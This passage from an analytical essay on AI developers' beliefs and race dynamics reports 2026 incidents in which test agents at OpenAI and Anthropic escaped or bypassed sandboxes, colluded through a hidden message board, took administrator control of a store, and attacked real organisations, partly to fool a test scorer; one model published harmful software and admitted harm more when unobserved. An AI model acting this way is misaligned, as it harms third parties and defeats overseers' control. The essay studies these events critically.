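Participants chose Unsafe almost equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the hypothesis that people would choose Safe more often at 90 percent. Players' general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices either. A group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, did behave differently, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this group chose Unsafe more or less often.

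In the main analysis, which covers 2,888 choices by 338 people, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the coefficient is about 0.61, or an odds ratio of about 1.8. If such a player had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival, the chance would be about 65 percent after an Unsafe one. The statistical model that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some groups of players being more reckless than others, gives a smaller coefficient of 0.28. That would raise the chance from 50 to 57 percent, and the result falls just short of statistical significance.

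The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. When both had just chosen Unsafe, the player in front was instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses of race position, so the findings are hypotheses for another experiment to test.

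The experiment also did not manipulate anyone's beliefs. Players could see their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk on screen, so they had no false beliefs about these to correct. At most, the results suggest that people act more recklessly when their rival really is reckless. Even this is uncertain, because each choice depended on everything earlier in the race, and the researchers warn against treating the association as cause and effect. To test the effect of a false belief about a rival, they would have to tell randomly chosen players that their rival was more reckless than it was, then correct some of them and see whether those players slowed down more than the rest.

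Real developers might also be less cautious than these players, because much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people. A player who suffered a setback lost only his own points.

### Signs of a response in China

Some evidence suggests that American talk of a race affects China. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens by declaring the United States to be in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. One remark can't show that any Chinese policy changed as a result.

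The belief can influence China more substantially through American chip controls. They give the Chinese government a strong reason to develop its own chips, and the guidelines of October 2026 call for self-reliance. But ChinaTalk notes that Beijing set up its first large semiconductor funds in 2014, eight years before the main American controls. Qian thinks the chip shortage has also encouraged Chinese scientists to favour approaches to AGI that need less computing power and more contact with the physical world. If Qian is right, controls that Americans adopted because they feared a Chinese sprint to AGI have made China less likely to compete using the same approach, at least for now.

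China's work on self-improving AI can be explained without appealing to American fear. Any software company gains by automating its own programming, and Qian argues that Chinese laboratories would do this whatever they believed about AGI. They may also be copying a method that seems to work for American laboratories.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk, despite the race. Trump met Xi at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Such an agreement could ease each side's fear that the other will speed up AI development, if each can check what the other is doing. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

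## AI developers' beliefs about their own systems

AI companies can test their own models, whereas they have to guess what their rivals are doing. In some tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, AI agents got online and broke into the systems of real organisations. The agents, which are models that can work alone on a task for hours, were practising hacking in environments that staff believed had no open connection to the internet. Both companies then published detailed accounts, which are some of the best evidence about what AI developers believed and whether learning the truth changed what they did.

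### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test without all the safeguards it puts on its public products, to find out what the models could do. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied four private collections of code.

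OpenAI's staff had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody at the company knew about. However, OpenAI's technical report describes a series of warnings that began in the spring. Without those warnings, the staff's belief about the sandbox would have been false but warranted, like Boeing's belief about cracks. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages, and others began using the store as a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through it. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

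On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the store, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Their repair happened to erase the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board.

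According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July repair had not understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Others in the company had seen the evidence weeks earlier. Turner found that information was similarly scattered during the incubation periods before the disasters he studied. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents.

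Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The belief that the July repair had solved the problem is harder to defend than the original trust in the sandbox. But the warnings look clearer to anyone who knows about the breach than they did in June. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, suggests that even people who study such risks for a living did not foresee an attack like this.

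OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An earlier version already monitored much of OpenAI's training, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. The estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

### What the agents got wrong

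Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models were just completing a task and hadn't known they were hacking. A month later, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found otherwise, after examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

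The agents generally recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help them cheat on the test and because they tended to help other agents. A few refused. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent soon took part. They understood that Hugging Face was not part of the exercise, so telling them it was real would have changed little.

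The agents were wrong about how their work would be checked. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the right code without solving the task. But they had read a public description of ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the code, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it.

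OpenAI says that in many cases this mistake kept agents working on the attack for days after they had the right answer. If they had known how the scorer worked, they could have handed in the code and stopped. The false belief therefore probably contributed to the harm. But correcting it would have been a poor remedy, because the agents would have scored well by cheating. Earlier training runs had rewarded them for cheating, and OpenAI thinks this may be why they tried it here.

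Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and could not examine its response to the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the records. Some of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

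### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into three organisations since April. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without escaping from the test environments.

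Neither company knew about the connection, but either could have checked. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had attacked real organisations. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic generally read a sample of its records after the fact, and a company that does this could easily go on believing that its tests were safe. Testing the connection before each run would have been much more informative. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single defence, the configuration of the environment.

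The clearest case of a false belief causing harm in the 2026 incidents is Anthropic's belief that its models could not reach anyone, which led it to run them without their usual safeguards. It stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found signs that the models could reach outsiders. It also thinks that no outsider would have suffered if the environments had been sealed. But testers can know that a model is online and still fail to prevent unauthorised actions. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a Claude model took a series of such actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

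### Rerunning the models

In July, Anthropic also blamed a false belief held by the models, saying they had attacked real systems because they thought everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models themselves. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution," but then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

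A later assessment by Anthropic largely withdrew this explanation. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had gone back to points in the original records, edited the evidence the model saw, and let it continue. Historians cannot run this kind of correction test, because they cannot replay NASA's decisions with one memo changed.

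| Model | What it did | How it described the target | What the reruns found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a company whose name resembled that of its fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often after clues that nobody had authorised this |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 systems ran | Simulated | Clearer signs of a real target made little difference, but unmistakable evidence stopped it |
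| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Simulated at first, then real, at which point it stopped | It kept attacking in most reruns |

Opus 4.7 had a false belief about permission, and correcting it reduced the harm. Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. The edited evidence made it more likely to acknowledge that its actions might hurt someone, but it continued anyway. In terms of the threshold model, it behaved like an actor with a very high threshold, which goes ahead unless it is almost certain that the harm is real. Raising the probability from 30 to 70 percent, for example, would not change such an actor's decision.

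Mythos 5 also resembled Clifford's shipowner. The copy that was trying to finish its task interpreted the evidence in the way that let it continue. When researchers showed pieces of the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier part of the run, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This could mean that some of its statements were insincere, though Anthropic's attempts to read its internal state offered only weak support for that. "Belief" may be a misleading word for whatever guides a language model, but the reruns measure its behavior, so their results don't depend on whether the word fits.

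In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target. The reruns suggest that this was partly luck. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the 30 percent figure may reveal little about how they would treat a real target.

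Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. It has agreed to let METR investigate all four.

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. Forlini (2026) reported a wider pause in August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The pause covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on the latest models that the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also kept much of the work on Astra, its next model, paused until it could move that work to more secure systems.

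Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. By the end of August, the tests and most of this training had resumed under new rules. Under one rule, testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Unlike a claim about the model's surroundings, an instruction can't turn out to be false.

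These pauses suggest that the companies ran the tests as they did partly because they trusted their safeguards. OpenAI describes the delays to its research as significant and costly. Publicity could also explain its response, because Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew who was responsible. Anthropic's halt is better evidence that information mattered, because it came a week before the company told the public, and the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing. But OpenAI's disclosure two days before that halt had shown how embarrassing such an incident could be.

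OpenAI stopped some training again in September, after the incidents with government websites that the Associated Press reported. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped plans for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its task in internal tests. The company apparently gave up a product because its own tests revealed a danger. But keeping a model from the public would not have protected Hugging Face, since OpenAI had never meant to release the model behind most of that attack.

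Neither company stopped building more capable models. Their mistaken trust in their safeguards can explain why they ran particular tests with poor protection, but not why they develop the technology at all.

The two companies mostly chose what to publish, and their accounts also leave out much of what an accident board would want to know. Investigators with legal powers could ask the staff on call why they let the June run continue and whether a deadline affected their advice. Feynman could compare what NASA's engineers and managers privately thought, and historians have Exxon's internal briefings, but outsiders have seen few such documents from AI companies.

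### What AI experts believe

Surveys show how well AI experts understand AI risks, but not how any company makes decisions. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of these, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The experts least familiar with such ideas were the least worried.

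That pattern might mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, but it could equally mean that people who are already worried read more about them, or that people who find the arguments weak don't bother to learn the vocabulary. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these possibilities, and people can know a term without judging the risk accurately.

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than estimates of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. An expert who makes this mistake could also underestimate what a model might do in a poorly sealed sandbox. But it isn't clear that people inside the leading companies share the error. They see new models months before anyone else,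 and their chief executives' public warnings are more alarming than most experts' views.

### Two opposed diagnoses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would kill everyone. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book, attributes efforts to build it partly to money and prestige, but more to mistakes in how developers think about the danger.

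AI developers may have grown used to extreme risks. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Even the lower figure is 10,000 times the bridge engineers' limit. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real danger is greater, because people who have never attempted a difficult project usually underestimate how hard it will be. They also suspect that some executives only half believe their own warnings and don't expect to see their friends and families die. In Mercier and Altay's terms, such warnings would express reflective beliefs, which people assert but don't fully act on.

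In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it's possible. He argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race to it care less about the damage they do on the way. In his view, this belief led OpenAI to run many agents with dangerous features and few restrictions to reach a milestone on a hacking test. He expects more cyberattacks of this kind, but not extinction.

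Newport, Yudkowsky and Soares all consider the AI companies reckless, but they disagree about which of the developers' beliefs is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers underestimate the danger of superintelligence. Newport thinks superintelligence isn't coming and wants developers to concentrate on useful products.

His confidence about superintelligence is hard to justify. One reader objected beneath his essay that models had gone from scoring under 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, to solving it within the year. This overstates the result, since the ARC Prize Foundation's comparable score for the best model in September was 62.7 percent. The progress is still rapid, and most experts have been too slow to expect it. But it doesn't show that superintelligence is close, because the test leaves out much of what such a system would have to do.

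Newport could be right about how the idea of superintelligence affects AI companies even if he is wrong about superintelligence itself. He bases this claim partly on conversations with people connected to the companies, which nobody else can check. He also concedes that OpenAI might have wanted a good score before going public. A company with purely commercial aims would have reason to run hacking tests, because it needs to know how people could misuse its products, and it might have been just as careless about the sandbox.

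The incidents don't fit neatly with the idea that belief in superintelligence makes people careless. Someone who expects AI to outwit its makers has an unusually strong reason to check that a sandbox works. Staff who resumed tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal system don't seem to have been acting on that expectation. They may have thought it applied only to later models, or held it half-heartedly, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe. OpenAI tightened its controls after the attack without giving up its belief in superintelligence, which suggests that the belief didn't require carelessness.

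Yudkowsky and Soares think developers should stop altogether, so they can treat almost any decision to continue as a sign of delusion or half-belief. They support their account of developers' psychology mostly with anecdotes about other scientists and impressions of people they have met, and they describe parts of it as a guess. A developer might instead have a well-considered estimate of the danger that is lower than theirs. The incidents don't show who is right about extinction, because these agents were trying to pass a test, not to escape human control permanently.

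### Executives who expect disaster and build anyway

Some AI executives have publicly given their own industry a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation for their actions. Yudkowsky and Soares quote several of them in the supplement to their book. Shortly before helping to found OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, a founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

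Incentives could explain why an executive keeps developing AI that he thinks might kill everyone, himself included, because nearly all of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose he thinks that AI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that his quitting would lower it to 19 percent. By staying, he adds one percentage point to his own risk of death, which he may accept in return for wealth, fame and interesting work. He also adds one point to the risk of eight billion other people, which comes to 80 million deaths on average. If he cares mainly about himself, he could still stay even if his beliefs about the risk were perfectly accurate.

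The one-point difference depends on what other developers do. Elon Musk, who had warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that he had held back until he realised it was happening with or without him, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. A company considering whether to withdraw is probably right to believe that others will carry on, partly because they all act on that belief. If they all stopped together, the risk would fall by much more than the sum of what each could achieve by stopping alone.

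The same belief can persuade someone who cares about everyone equally. If he thinks the risk is 20 percent with his company in the lead and 21 percent with a rival in the lead, he will want to stay. This reasoning assumes that his company is safer than its rivals, and the companies can't all be right about that. The incidents of 2026 give each of them reason to doubt it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a great deal about safety, and both misjudged whether their own test environments were secure.

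AI executives could have several reasons to warn of dangers they don't believe in. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that around 2015 a talented executive could raise tens of millions of dollars by saying that AI might end the world. A warning can also advertise how powerful a product is. On the other hand, few industries attract customers by saying that their products may kill them, and such warnings give governments a reason to regulate. A shipowner could show that he sincerely believed his ship was safe by putting his own family on board, but an AI executive can't prove his sincerity this way because his family is exposed to the risk whatever he believes.

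The reasons developers give can also change while their conduct stays the same. The supplement reports that AI researchers now often say China will build superintelligence if they don't, although people did not say this when OpenAI began. Many Manhattan Project scientists also changed their reasons after Germany dropped out of the race. In both cases the later reason may be sincere, but it can't explain why the work started.

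A few developers may continue building AI because they would not regard human replacement by AI as a disaster. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI replaced humanity. Someone who thinks it would not be so bad is not making a correctable factual mistake about the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably argue that someone who sincerely thought both stopping alone and racing would be terrible should at least be looking for an agreement under which everyone slows down. When they wrote, they saw little sign of this. In August 2026, Anthropic said that the industry should adopt a lawful and verifiable way to slow down together as soon as possible. This is some evidence that Anthropic believes its own warnings, though asking for an agreement is much easier for a company than keeping one.
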